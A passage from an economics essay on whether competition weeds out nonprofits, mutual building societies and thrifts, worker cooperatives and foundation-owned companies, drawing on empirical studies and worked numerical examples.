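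Part of the reason may be that Medicaid covers many long-stay residents at rates set by each state, so a home can't earn a higher price from them by being trustworthy. In Eggleston's data, the nonprofit share of nursing home beds rises with the income of the area, which fits this explanation. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a Wisconsin study in which people who paid their own bills favoured nonprofit homes. But public insurers also cover most US hospital patients, and nonprofits have kept their share of the hospital industry for decades.

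Even private buyers may not pay much extra for nonprofit care, since the study of nursing home prices mentioned earlier found no significant premium. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,168 homes, 41 percent of them for-profit, and found that the for-profit homes charged about 10 percent less and did worse in five of six categories of quality. Some German families may knowingly choose cheaper care, which would be an ordinary trade-off between price and quality rather than contract failure.

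Families do seem to notice a difference between homes once a relative has moved in. In *Do Nursing Home Chain Size and Proprietary Status Affect Experiences With Care?*, consumers in Maryland gave independent nonprofits an overall rating of 8.9, independent for-profits 8.5, and for-profit chains between 7.9 and 8.2. But moving a frail parent again is hard, so a bad home may keep the resident anyway.

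Nonprofits may also improve their rivals. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite research that associated a higher nonprofit share of the local market with better care in both nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. In hospital markets the influence went the other way, and nonprofits near many for-profits behaved more like for-profits.

Private equity firms have meanwhile bought nursing homes. Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, followed residents of 302 homes that these firms bought and of 9,562 other for-profit homes. After the purchases, residents cost more to treat, made more emergency visits and had more hospital stays for conditions that good routine care should control. All the homes were for-profit, so legal form can't explain the difference. How hard owners press for profit may matter as much as legal form. In the Netherlands,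 where private equity also owns some nursing homes, four chains run about 40 percent of the for-profit homes, according to *For-Profit Nursing Homes in the Netherlands*.

### Hospice and child care

Nonprofits started most of the early US hospices, but for-profits grew from about 30 percent of US hospices in 2000 to about three quarters in 2021, according to the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. Most of the change came from new for-profits opening, while the number of nonprofits fell only a little. Nonprofits lost this share even though hospice care should suit them even better than nursing home care does, because the patient is dying and the family will probably never buy the service again.

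Medicare pays for most hospice care at a fixed daily rate, so trust can bring a hospice more patients but not a higher price. A patient who needs little care for many months is profitable at that rate. Nonprofit hospices survived, but their share of the industry fell sharply as it grew.

Child care differs in that parents mostly pay for it themselves and see their children every evening. They still can't watch the staff during the day, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that parents who pay in advance worry that a centre will hire cheaper, less competent teachers. They gave child care as an example of an industry that nonprofits dominate, which is hard to reconcile with the large for-profit chains, such as KinderCare and Bright Horizons, that operate across the United States. Glaeser and Shleifer's model allows both kinds of centre to exist if parents differ in how much they care about what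 they can't see, but then it no longer predicts which kind will be larger.

### Giving to charity instead of becoming one

An ordinary company can also give up some profit to look trustworthy. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a Substitute for Reputation*, studied eBay sellers who listed the same product both with and without a promise to donate part of the price. Buyers responded well to the charity listings, and most of the benefit went to sellers without long histories, who had few other ways to show they were honest. Sellers who linked more of their sales to charity also drew fewer complaints, so buyers seem to have been right to trust them.

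This is unusually clean evidence that customers reward a seller for giving up money, because each seller serves as his own comparison. It also suggests that the reward shrinks once customers have better evidence to judge a seller by. A seller with thousands of good reviews gains little from donating, and a nursing home with an excellent local reputation may likewise gain little from being a nonprofit.

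### Whether buyers know, and what else protects them

Buyers can pay extra for a nonprofit nursing home only if they know it is a nonprofit. Many don't know, and a family with three days to find a bed has little time to ask. Doctors and hospital staff who refer patients may know more, and Arrow included referring doctors among those who might prefer nonprofits. Their referrals could fill a nonprofit's beds but would not by themselves raise its price.

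The rival explanation is subsidies, which Arrow called the simplest. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that nonprofits such as the Sierra Club existed long before the US income tax, and that in 1994 some 55 percent of donors came from households earning under $40,000, which gained little from the charitable deduction. This shows that nonprofits can arise without tax breaks, but not that today's nonprofits would keep their market share without them.

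*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) goes further, arguing that nonprofit managers also gain from cheating, because poor care takes less effort as well as less money. Buyers who can't tell good care from bad won't pay for good care, so the price falls until every provider offers the worst care. The paper adds that inefficient providers give up the least by becoming nonprofits, so buyers can infer little about quality from nonprofit status.

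Both points have some force in the nursing home example. If withholding an hour of care also saved the founder effort he valued at $64, that saving would cancel his loss of reputation or self-respect, and he would give as little care as he could under either legal form. Glaeser and Shleifer also find that high-cost providers are more likely to choose nonprofit status. The dispute therefore depends on whether providers care more about their conscience and reputation than about avoiding the effort of good care. The Minnesota and monitoring studies suggest that in nursing homes they often do, since for-profits and nonprofits would otherwise give equally bad care where nobody monitors it.

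Regulators can also do some, but not all, of the checking for families. In five large states, federal inspectors concluded that state inspectors had missed serious problems in 8 to 33 percent of the nursing home inspections they compared, according to a government report that Ben-Ner and colleagues cite.

Public ratings should weaken nonprofits' advantage by making quality visible, and some evidence suggests that they attract for-profits. In 2016 Minnesota raised what it paid nursing homes and tied the increase to a quality score. More homes then changed owners, and *Ownership Change and Care Quality* (Hass, Abrahamson and Arling, 2022) reports that the buyers were mainly for-profits from other states, several of them private equity firms. But the higher pay alone could have attracted these buyers.

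A better rating does not always mean better care. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 294 US agencies that send nurses and aides to people's homes. After a change of owner, the agencies' star ratings rose, especially when a for-profit took over from a nonprofit or a government. But patients went to hospital and to emergency departments about as often as before, and the agencies employed fewer staff.

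## Building societies, savings banks and insurers that gave up mutual ownership

Savers have much the same problem as families choosing a nursing home, because they can't see what happens to their money after they hand it over. Many savers in the United States once chose mutual savings banks, which have no shareholders, and many in Britain chose building societies, mutuals that lend savings to house buyers. Most of the biggest building societies, and many American savings institutions and life insurers, have since become shareholder-owned companies. These conversions, called demutualizations, let us test the selection argument because the firms changed owners but kept their customers and branches. If mutual ownership had made them unfit, they should have done better after converting.

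### Why savers trusted a bank without shareholders

Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, asked why mutual banks flourished for a century before New Deal regulations protected them, even though their managers answer to almost nobody. A mutual's customers own it in name and often have a vote, but hardly any use it. In 1968, when Prudential was a mutual life insurer, only 593 of its 18.7 million policyholders voted. Managers can overpay themselves and hire their relatives, so a mutual's costs should be higher than those of a bank with watchful shareholders.

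Rasmusen argues that managers with comfortable jobs are cautious. Suppose a bank takes in $100 and promises to pay back $110. A safe investment would turn the $100 into $120, and a reckless one would turn it into either $180 or $10 with equal chances, an average of $95. Shareholders with little of their own money in the bank prefer the reckless one. They gain $70 half the time, and the depositors bear most of the loss the other half, so the shareholders gain $35 on average instead of $10. The manager of a mutual can't keep the $70, and he loses a pleasant job if the bank fails, so he picks the safe investment. Savers who can't monitor a bank will accept a lower interest rate in return for that safety.

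Failure records fit this account. In the worst year of the Great Depression, nearly 28 percent of US commercial banks failed, compared with 0.8 percent of savings and loans (mostly mutual lenders to house buyers) and hardly any mutual savings banks. Federal deposit insurance, introduced in the 1930s, made all banks about equally safe for small savers. Rasmusen thought that only favourable regulation had kept mutuals competitive since then. Congress removed much of that regulation in 1980 and 1982, and he expected mutual banks to disappear gradually.

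### How the British societies converted

Early building societies were temporary. From the 1770s, members paid in regularly until each had a house, and then they wound the society up. Permanent societies, which also took money from savers who didn't want a house, appeared in 1845.

*Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) explains that owning a permanent building society meant very little. Each member had one vote, however much they had saved. Members could withdraw their savings, but they could not take a share of the reserves without dissolving the society, which required the signatures of three quarters of the members, holding two thirds of the shares. Each generation therefore left the reserves to the next, and by the mid-1990s the societies had reportedly built up £16 billion in reserves.

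The Building Societies Act 1986 let members vote to turn their society into a company and receive free shares in it. It also let societies offer more of the services that banks offered. A conversion needed the approval of a majority of the borrowers who voted and three quarters of the savers who voted, with at least 20 percent of savers taking part. Observers at the time expected a handful of conversions at most.

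Parliament expected that some people might join a society just to collect the shares, so it tried to limit special rights to shares to people who had been members for at least two years. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, also wanted to give free shares to newer members when it converted in 1989, and it brought a test case. The judge found the point "very obscure" and allowed the shares. After that, anyone who guessed which society would convert next could open an account, often with as little as £100, and wait for the windfall. The British press called these savers carpetbaggers.

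Cheltenham & Gloucester left the building society sector in 1995 and National & Provincial in 1996. Five more societies, including Halifax, the largest, followed in 1997. Together, those five held 60 percent of all building society assets. Managers proposed nearly all the conversions. The exception was Bradford & Bingley, whose members voted in April 1999 to convert against the board's advice. Overall, 62 percent of voters supported conversion, although 60 percent of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The result fell short of the legal threshold, but the board went ahead. Supporters had expected an average payout of £2,000, but members received shares worth £610.

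Most of the remaining societies then required new members to sign over any future windfall to charity, which removed the incentive to join for the payout. A 1997 act let societies demand more signatures before members could force a vote, and some suspended people they suspected of joining for a windfall. Members of Nationwide and Britannia voted against conversion. No large society has converted since 2000, although the small Kent Reliance transferred its business to a bank in 2011.

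### Capital, managers and windfalls

Halifax, Northern Rock and others said they were converting to get easier access to capital, since a mutual can't sell ordinary shares. A parliamentary group accepted this explanation in 2004, according to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*. But the converted societies did not use their new freedom to build up capital. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, compared all ten converted societies with seven banks and the ten largest societies that stayed mutual. The typical converting society's capital fell from 4.9 percent of its assets before conversion to 4.5 percent in the five years afterwards. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, examined each conversion and concluded that changes in the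 industry had made conversion necessary only where a larger company took over a small society.

Managers could gain personally from giving up mutual ownership. When Lloyds Bank took over Cheltenham & Gloucester, the chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his salary. Shiwakoti and two co-authors found that directors received large pay rises after conversions, and considered the prospect of these rises a major cause of conversion. The law also protected a newly converted society from hostile takeover for five years.

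Members mostly voted to take the windfall. Whether they gained depended on how much business they did with the society. In 1999 the gap between the interest rates building societies charged borrowers and paid savers was about half a percentage point narrower than at the large commercial lenders. If borrowers and savers each bore half of that difference after a conversion, a family with a £60,000 mortgage would pay £150 more a year and use up a £610 windfall in about four years. Cook and colleagues also report four years as the typical break-even time for a mortgage payer. A carpetbagger who had deposited £100 to qualify for the windfall would lose 25 pence a year.

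Members can gain by converting a society even when it is worth more as a mutual. Suppose a society gives its members £70 million a year through better interest rates and could do so indefinitely. As a bank, it would charge what other banks charge and make £50 million a year for its shareholders. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the £70 million a year is worth £875 million and the £50 million a year is worth £625 million. But if current members will stay for only seven more years, the better rates are worth about £364 million to them. They can sell the bank for £625 million, so they vote to convert, and future customers have no say.

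A society could cover its costs, keep its customers and charge them less than its rivals did, and still cease to be a mutual because its reserves were large enough to be worth sharing out. Alchian, Enke and Friedman had a different kind of removal in mind. According to Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed*, members who had since died had built up some of those reserves. In the United States, too, life insurers with larger surpluses were more likely to convert, according to a 1999 study that Cook and colleagues cite. A mutual that had spent all its surplus on its members would have given them less reason to convert it, but it would also have had less protection in a bad year.

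### Profits after conversion

The comparison by Shiwakoti and colleagues covers the three years before each conversion and the five years after it. The table gives the median for each group, and the mutuals' figures cover the same years as the converted societies' figures.

| | Converted societies, before | Converted societies, after | Remaining mutuals, before | Remaining mutuals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
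| Profit before tax, per £100 of capital | £22.41 | £25.02 | £16.10 | £13.19 |
| Profit kept in the business, per £100 of capital | £12.45 | £8.44 | £10.85 | £9.25 |
| Net interest earned, per £100 of interest-earning assets | £3.28 | £1.81 | £3.04 | £1.28 |
| Running costs, per £100 of assets | £1.35 | £1.28 | £1.36 | £0.93 |
| Share of funds from ordinary savers | 75% | 67% | 79% | 75% |

The converted societies earned nearly twice as much on their capital as the remaining mutuals, but after paying tax and dividends they retained slightly less. Both groups' assets grew by about 13 percent a year, so selection through growth did not favour the converted societies, even in the years when they were doing well. The remaining mutuals resemble the patient owner's firm in Blume and Easley's model, which keeps up with a more profitable firm because its owner takes less out of it.

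Some of the extra profit came from customers. Net interest fell in both groups, but the gap between them widened from 24 pence to 53 pence per £100 of assets. In 1998, nine of the ten cheapest among Britain's 30 largest mortgage lenders were building societies, and nine of the ten most expensive were banks. Cook and colleagues collected this price evidence with funding from the Building Societies Association, the societies' trade body, but Shiwakoti and colleagues cite a separate study that also found the widest margins at converted societies.

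Efficiency is harder to judge. Running costs per pound of assets were the same in both groups before the conversions and 38 percent higher at the converted societies afterwards. Relative to income, however, the converted societies' costs were lower, because they earned more per pound of assets. They had also moved into other financial services, which cost more to run than mortgages. After adjusting for such differences, Shiwakoti and colleagues found no significant change in efficiency, although supporters of conversion had promised lower costs.

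### The crisis of 2008

The converted societies borrowed more from other financial institutions and relied less on savers. Institutions can stop lending within weeks, as they did in 2007. Just before the crisis, the converted societies had lent about £400 for every £100 of deposits, compared with £126 at building societies and £115 at banks. Northern Rock, with more than £850, probably accounts for much of the difference. In 2006 it was the sector's success story, and its spokesperson told a parliamentary inquiry that mutual status "does not encourage efficiency", according to the trade publication MPA.

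The Building Societies Association records what became of each society.

| Society | Converted or joined a bank | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | The Spanish bank Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995 | Lloyds Bank took it over at once |
| National & Provincial | 1996 | Abbey National took it over at once |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
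| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, which Lloyds took over in January 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | 1997 | Bank of Ireland took it over at once |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999 | Halifax took it over at once |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | In September 2008 the government nationalised its mortgages and Santander took its savings accounts |

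None of the ten building societies that gave up mutual ownership is still independent. Four never traded as independent companies, and two more were taken over before the crisis, which was possible only because they had converted. Of the four that failed in 2008 and 2009, the government nationalised two and encouraged Lloyds to take over a third, HBOS, to avoid nationalising it. HBOS is a doubtful case because half of it had always been a bank.

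Staying mutual did not guarantee independence either. Of the ten mutuals in the comparison, four had merged or joined another group by 2010. Portman, Derbyshire and Chelsea merged into larger building societies, and Britannia joined a group owned by the Co-operative movement. Dunfermline, a smaller society, failed in March 2009, and Nationwide took over most of its business. But other mutuals generally took over troubled or shrinking societies, so their members still belonged to a mutual.

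Ownership was not the only reason the mutuals were cautious. The law required building societies to raise at least half of their funds from individual members, so none of them could have relied on wholesale funding as heavily as Northern Rock did.

### The societies that remain

Ten of the 15 largest building societies had given up mutual ownership by 2000, taking about 80 percent of the sector's assets with them. The remaining societies held 22 percent of Britain's outstanding mortgages in 2017. By March 2026, building societies and banks owned by mutuals held 29 percent of mortgages, worth £499 billion, and 23 percent of savings, according to MPA's *Building societies account for nearly a third of all first-time buyer lending*.

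Part of this growth came from buying banks. The Building Societies Association's *Mergers and conversions* records that Nationwide acquired Virgin Money in October 2024 and Coventry acquired the Co-operative Bank in January 2025. Virgin Money had bought Northern Rock's branches and savings business from the government in 2012. The Co-operative Bank had absorbed Britannia, which had earlier bought the branches of Bristol & West. Parts of two converted societies, Northern Rock and Bristol & West, are now under mutual ownership again, which is hard to explain if mutuals were an outdated form that competition was eliminating.

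They may have recovered partly because the charity clause removed most of the incentive to break them up. If so, the societies that survived are those that made their reserves hard for members to claim, and they may not be the ones that served their members best.

### American insurers and savings institutions

Several of the largest US life insurers, including MetLife and John Hancock in 2000 and Prudential in 2001, converted at about the same time as the last British societies. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010), as summarised by Shiwakoti and colleagues, reported that insurers that converted between 1995 and 2004 became more efficient. This is the best support here for the view that mutual ownership had been holding firms back. But Jeng, Lai and McNamara (2007) found no improvement among insurers that had converted before 1995.

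Savings and loans converted earlier and in much larger numbers. Federal regulators began allowing conversions again in 1976, after a twelve-year ban, and more than 205 savings and loans had converted by the time Rasmusen wrote. Managers received rights to buy the new shares, which were usually cheap. In Britain only successful societies converted, but American regulators also pushed failing mutuals to convert to raise new capital. Any comparison of mutual and shareholder-owned savings and loans in the 1980s therefore mixes up the effects of ownership with those of near-bankruptcy.

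Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, avoided most of this problem by studying a later crisis. They followed 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts (savings and loans, savings banks and cooperative banks). Mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts operate under the same regulations, unlike British building societies and banks. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3 percent of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5 percent of the shareholder-owned thrifts.

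Some of that difference came from local house prices, capital and other factors that varied between the groups. After adjusting for them, Balla and colleagues predicted that an average thrift had a 2.5 percent chance of failing, which would rise to about 4.4 percent if it had shareholders. Loans to property developers were the only kind of lending that predicted failure. During the boom, mutuals increased their share of such loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than other thrifts.

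This is what Rasmusen's model implies about managers, and it also complicates his forecast. Deposit insurance took away savers' reason to prefer a mutual, but it also let shareholders gamble without paying depositors more, so some of the profit of a thrift with shareholders came at the insurer's expense. An investor comparing returns in 2005 would have picked the thrifts that were more likely to fail.

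At the end of 2024, 388 of the country's 547 thrifts were mutuals. That is 71 percent, up from 64 percent in the 2006 sample, although the sample left out the largest and newest thrifts. The number of mutual thrifts has fallen sharply, as Rasmusen expected, but thrifts with shareholders have disappeared faster, often because another bank bought them. Credit unions, which are all mutuals, now hold $2.3 trillion in assets, nearly twice as much as all thrifts together. They pay no federal income tax, so we can't tell from their size whether mutuals could compete without favourable treatment.

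## Worker cooperatives, foundation-owned companies and access to capital

The selection argument doesn't easily explain why worker cooperatives are rare almost everywhere, because in the best studies they fail no more often than ordinary companies, and sometimes less often. Italy has more of them than any other market economy, but in 1996 they made up only 1 percent of its establishments and employed 4 percent of its workers (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006, *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*). If competition isn't removing cooperatives, then either few people start them or they grow slowly. Economists often blame both on a shortage of capital, which nonprofits face too.

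### Growing without shareholders

An ordinary company that wants to expand can sell new shares, which give buyers a claim on its profits and usually a vote. A nonprofit can't offer a claim on its profits, and a worker cooperative can't offer many votes without its workers losing control. Both therefore face a capital constraint, because they have to fund their growth from surplus, loans and gifts.

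A nonprofit that owns $100 million of buildings and equipment, earns a 6 percent surplus on them and reinvests all of it needs about 12 years to double in size. A rival company with the same earnings can double at once by selling $100 million of new shares, if investors will accept a 6 percent return. If demand for the service has just doubled, the company can take all of the new business.

Borrowing lets the nonprofit expand quickly, but mostly only once. If a bank lends it $100 million at 5 percent, the nonprofit too can double immediately. It then earns $12 million a year and pays the bank $5 million, so its own capital grows by 7 percent a year, and the next doubling takes about ten years. Hansmann's 1981 paper *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* explains why banks won't simply lend more. As debt approaches the full value of a nonprofit's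 assets, the lender can no longer count on recovering its money by selling them, and every bad year means another costly renegotiation. Gifts are an uncertain source of capital, and nonprofits that rely on fees receive few.

Hansmann thought this was the best justification for exempting nonprofits from corporate income tax. A nonprofit that only breaks even would owe no income tax even without the exemption, so it matters to those that are saving or growing. He estimated that the tax would cut their retained earnings roughly in half. The nonprofit in the example would then grow by 3 percent a year and take 23 years to double. At the current federal rate of 21 percent it would take 15 years, so the exemption now offsets a smaller disadvantage than it did in 1981.

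Hansmann also points out that a nonprofit has no investors to pay, so if its costs and prices match those of its for-profit rivals, it can reinvest its whole return on capital in expansion. Whether nonprofits gain or lose market share then depends on how fast the market grows. The table's figures are for hypothetical nonprofits that start with 10 percent of the market, earn a 6 percent return on capital and reinvest all of it.

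| Yearly growth in demand | Nonprofits' share after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% |
| 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

In the bottom row, every nonprofit is ten times its original size after 40 years, but together they barely show up in the statistics. The result in the top row requires managers who want to expand. If managers instead spend the surplus on serving more people now, their nonprofits will stay the same size indefinitely.

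Hansmann cites two pieces of evidence that lack of capital slows nonprofits' growth. In 1975 nonprofits ran a smaller share of private nursing homes in states where the elderly population had grown quickly, and in the 1960s for-profit hospitals gained most on nonprofit ones in states with fast-growing populations. The later spread of for-profit hospices fits the same pattern. But he concedes that nonprofit managers, who can't keep the profits, may have less reason to expand quickly. Mission clinics like those in Lakdawalla and Philipson's model also lose share in a growing town without being short of money. The pattern is real, but we can't tell from it how much is due to lack of capital.

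The case for the exemption has had a mixed reception. Goodspeed and Kenyon (1993), in *The Nonprofit Sector's Capital Constraint*, found that it depends heavily on how the exemption affects nonprofits' output. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* argues that Hansmann's ideas explain nonprofits better than they support their exemption. The Tax Foundation (2024) proposes taxing all nonprofit income except donations, to put nonprofits on the same footing as for-profit firms. Such a tax would fall mainly on fee-charging nonprofits that are trying to grow, the ones Hansmann wanted to help.

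### Lending to 250 bosses

Plywood mills in the Pacific Northwest were for decades the largest group of worker-owned manufacturers in the United States. According to Craig and Pencavel (1995), in *Participation and Productivity*, a cooperative usually tried to raise money by selling one share for each job at a price a working household could afford. That rarely brought in enough, and many mills asked their members for more money soon after opening.

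Banks would lend for stocks of wood but were warier of long-term loans. They usually wanted a mortgage on the mill or a ceiling on members' pay, since workers who set their own wages could pay themselves first and leave the bank with the loss. Banks also preferred to deal with one person who could make decisions. A manager whose mill had converted from a cooperative to private ownership recalled that before the change, "I had 250 bosses". The most common outside lender was a federal agency, the Small Business Administration, which lent only to mills that private lenders had turned down.

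Members also took a large risk. In the 1980s a share in one of the more profitable cooperative mills cost over $80,000, which could be most of what a worker owned. If the mill failed, he lost both his job and his savings. An employee of an ordinary mill could invest his savings elsewhere.

Cooperatives whose members own no shares they can sell, including most in Uruguay, also face what economists call the horizon problem. Suppose a new machine costs $10,000 per member and brings in $1,500 per member each year for 15 years. A member who stays all 15 years gets back $22,500, but one who retires in five gets only $7,500 and should vote against buying it.

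Tradable shares ought to solve this, because a retiring member can sell his claim on the machine's future earnings. The plywood mills had such shares, but Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, found that they sold for less than they were worth, which made membership extremely profitable for those who bought in. Apparently too few workers could raise the money to bid the price up.

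There is less evidence that cooperatives end up short of equipment. Pencavel and colleagues compared capital per worker within Italian industries and found that cooperatives were more common at both the high and low extremes, but not short of capital in general. In *Buying Out the Means of Production*, Benveniste (2026) found that Italian firms bought by their workers had 21 percent less in assets per worker than comparable firms. The study had accounts for only 34 buyouts, too few to tell whether the gap was due to chance.

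### How long cooperatives last

The most direct evidence on survival comes from Uruguay. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, used social security records to follow 29,125 firms, 223 of them worker-managed, that opened between 1997 and 2009. By the end of the period, 40 percent of the worker-managed firms and 53 percent of the others had closed.

That comparison is unfair to the ordinary firms, most of which had fewer than the six workers the law requires for a cooperative. Cooperatives also paid no employer payroll tax for their members. After dropping the smallest firms and adjusting for tax, Burdín found that a worker-managed firm was still 29 percent less likely to close at any given age. If 50 of 100 ordinary firms survive to some age, about 61 of 100 worker-managed firms do.

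The cooperatives' survival advantage was slightly wider in Uruguay's boom of 2004–2007 than in the crisis of 1999–2002, when unemployment reached 17 percent. This counts against the explanation that workers keep a hopeless firm going because they have no other job to go to. Burdín traces about a third of the advantage to steadier employment. Members in effect take a pay cut instead of laying one another off. In Pencavel and colleagues' Italian data, when sales moved unexpectedly by 10 percent, ordinary firms changed their employment by almost 4 percent and cooperatives by less than 3 percent, while pay moved at least twice as much in the cooperatives.

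The advantage came from service firms. In manufacturing and transport, Burdín found no significant difference in closures. Services need less equipment, so we would expect cooperatives to do best there if access to capital is their weak point.

Worker buyouts in Italy allow a closer comparison because the workers took over existing firms. Benveniste matched 93 buyouts with 326 similar firms that restructured in the same years and kept conventional owners. Survival rates were the same after one year, but after five years the buyouts' rate was 13 percentage points higher, at roughly 81 percent compared with 68 percent. Workers' basic pay fell by about 9 percent, but they also became entitled to a share of profits, which may have made up the difference in good years. Profit sharing also makes a firm less likely to go bankrupt, because its labor costs fall when profits do.

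Public money may explain part of this result. A state-backed agency could match the workers' investment and lend them twice that amount, so workers who put in €500,000 could start with €2 million. The other firms could apply for ordinary small-business schemes, but Benveniste couldn't observe which of them did.

Craig and Pencavel saw no material difference between the failure rates of cooperative and conventional plywood mills. They estimate that cooperatives' share of the Pacific Northwest's output stayed between 40 and 50 percent from 1968 to 1986. But the region's own share of US plywood output fell from 99 percent in 1960 to 23 percent in 1992, as the industry moved to the American South.

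These studies rule out the simplest version of the selection argument, that worker-run firms are rare because they fail. *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?* (Burdin 2014), a published version of Burdín's study, reaches the same conclusion. The studies don't show that a typical company would last longer if its workers owned it. If only determined groups with sound plans can raise the money, the cooperatives that open will be better than average, and making them easier to start might raise their failure rate.

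### Few founders

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the new firms in the Uruguayan records were worker-managed. Each year, new cooperatives equalled about 10 percent of existing ones and 7 percent closed, so their number grew, while ordinary firms opened and closed at the same rate, 11 percent. Even with fewer closures, cooperatives were so rare that they would need about 80 years at those rates to go from 1 percent of firms to 10 percent.

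Few people found cooperatives, partly because doing so pays badly. Someone might have an idea for a business that would employ 20 people and earn $200,000 a year after normal wages. If she owned the company, she would keep the $200,000, but as one of 20 equal members of a cooperative she would get $10,000 for the same idea and most of the same work.

People who found cooperatives tend to have a particular reason. Many of the plywood workers were copying the Olympia Veneer Company, the first cooperative mill, which had become extraordinarily profitable. Two Tacoma sawmill workers started it, according to the American Plywood Association's *Plywood in Retrospect*. Most of the other cooperative mills opened in the ten years after the Second World War. Some were started by promoters who had little interest in working there and wanted a quick return, and others bought mills whose private owners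 were giving up on them. None of the cooperatives that Craig and Pencavel studied opened between 1968 and 1986.

In Italy the number of new cooperatives has risen and fallen with public support. Almost 1,300 opened in 1977–79 under a programme for unemployed young people. The state agency backed 310 worker buyouts between 1986 and 2021, but a change in the law stopped new financing from 2001 until 2010. Some workers found out about buyouts only because a bankruptcy administrator or an accountant mentioned them. Many workers also decline the chance to join one. In the first year, employment in the bought-out firms dropped by about 36 percent relative to other restructured firms. Benveniste thinks most of those who left did so by choice, because joining meant risking their unemployment benefits and severance pay on the firm. After two years, new hires had closed the gap.

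### Selling a successful cooperative

Olympia Veneer didn't fail. When members left, the company bought back their shares and hired ordinary employees in their place. By the early 1950s only a few of the workers were owners, and in 1954 those owners sold the company to the United States Plywood Corporation.

Members of a successful cooperative can gain by replacing retiring members with hired workers. Suppose a mill with 100 members earns $2 million a year after paying everyone a normal wage, and a buyer would give ten times that for it. Each member gets $20,000 a year, and a share is worth $200,000, which a young mill worker can't pay. So when a member retires, the others buy his share for less and hire a replacement. Once only 20 members are left, each gets $100,000 a year and would get $1 million from a sale. Workers' lack of money therefore makes cooperatives hard to start and also pushes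 successful ones toward conversion into conventional firms.

Other plywood cooperatives sold out because they were in trouble. According to a later introduction to *America's Worker-Owned Plywood Firms* (1974), larger conventional companies absorbed some of the 18 worker-owned firms that existed in 1974, and several others closed when their owners reached retirement age. These endings have very different implications for the selection argument, but all of them reduce the number of cooperatives.

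The law can make selling a cooperative less attractive to its members. Italian cooperatives must put at least 30 percent of their profits into reserves that members can never share out, and outside financiers may hold at most a third of the votes. Like the charity clause at British building societies, the reserves reduce what members would gain from a sale, and they also provide capital that nobody can withdraw. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a review of the evidence, reports that worker cooperatives retain a larger share of their profits than other businesses do. But because members can't get this money back, they have less reason to invest their own.

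### Companies that belong to a foundation

Foundations control some large companies in Denmark and Germany. Economists call these owners industrial foundations. Some of the companies sell shares to the public, and others could, while the foundation keeps control. Typically the founder gave the foundation his company and a charter that requires it to look after the business and spend its dividends on a public purpose, such as science.

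The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk owns about 28 percent of its shares but has about 77 percent of the votes, because the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as those the public can buy. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer in the same way with about 30 percent of the shares. At the engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the shares but has no votes, and a separate trust has nearly all the votes.

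Unequal voting rights let a foundation-owned company raise much more outside capital while the foundation keeps control. Suppose a foundation owns all of a company worth $1 billion, and its shares carry ten votes each while new shares carry one. The company can raise almost $10 billion from the public before the foundation loses its majority. A nonprofit that started at $1 billion and grew by 6 percent a year would take about 41 years to reach the resulting size of almost $11 billion.

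The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own at least 51 percent of Carlsberg's share capital, so the company could issue new shares only if the foundation could afford to buy its portion. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to 25 percent but kept the requirement that it hold a majority of votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

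Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that those listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies, which counts against the view that a firm needs owners with their own money at stake. Low debt and an owner who can't easily sell would explain the long survival, much as large reserves help firms survive in Dutta and Radner's model.

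The comparison favors foundation-owned companies, though, because founders usually hand over a company that has already succeeded, so the weakest firms never get a foundation. Among foundation-owned companies, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found better results where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers, which suggests that somebody still has to act like an owner. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation forced out the chairman and most of the independent directors.

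The law partly explains why foundation ownership is common in Denmark and rare in the United States. Since 1969, American private foundations have generally not been allowed to hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, counting shares owned by their insiders. An American founder who tried to copy Carlsberg's ownership would have faced tax penalties however well the company competed. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust, which have some power over companies with outside investors, use different legal arrangements.

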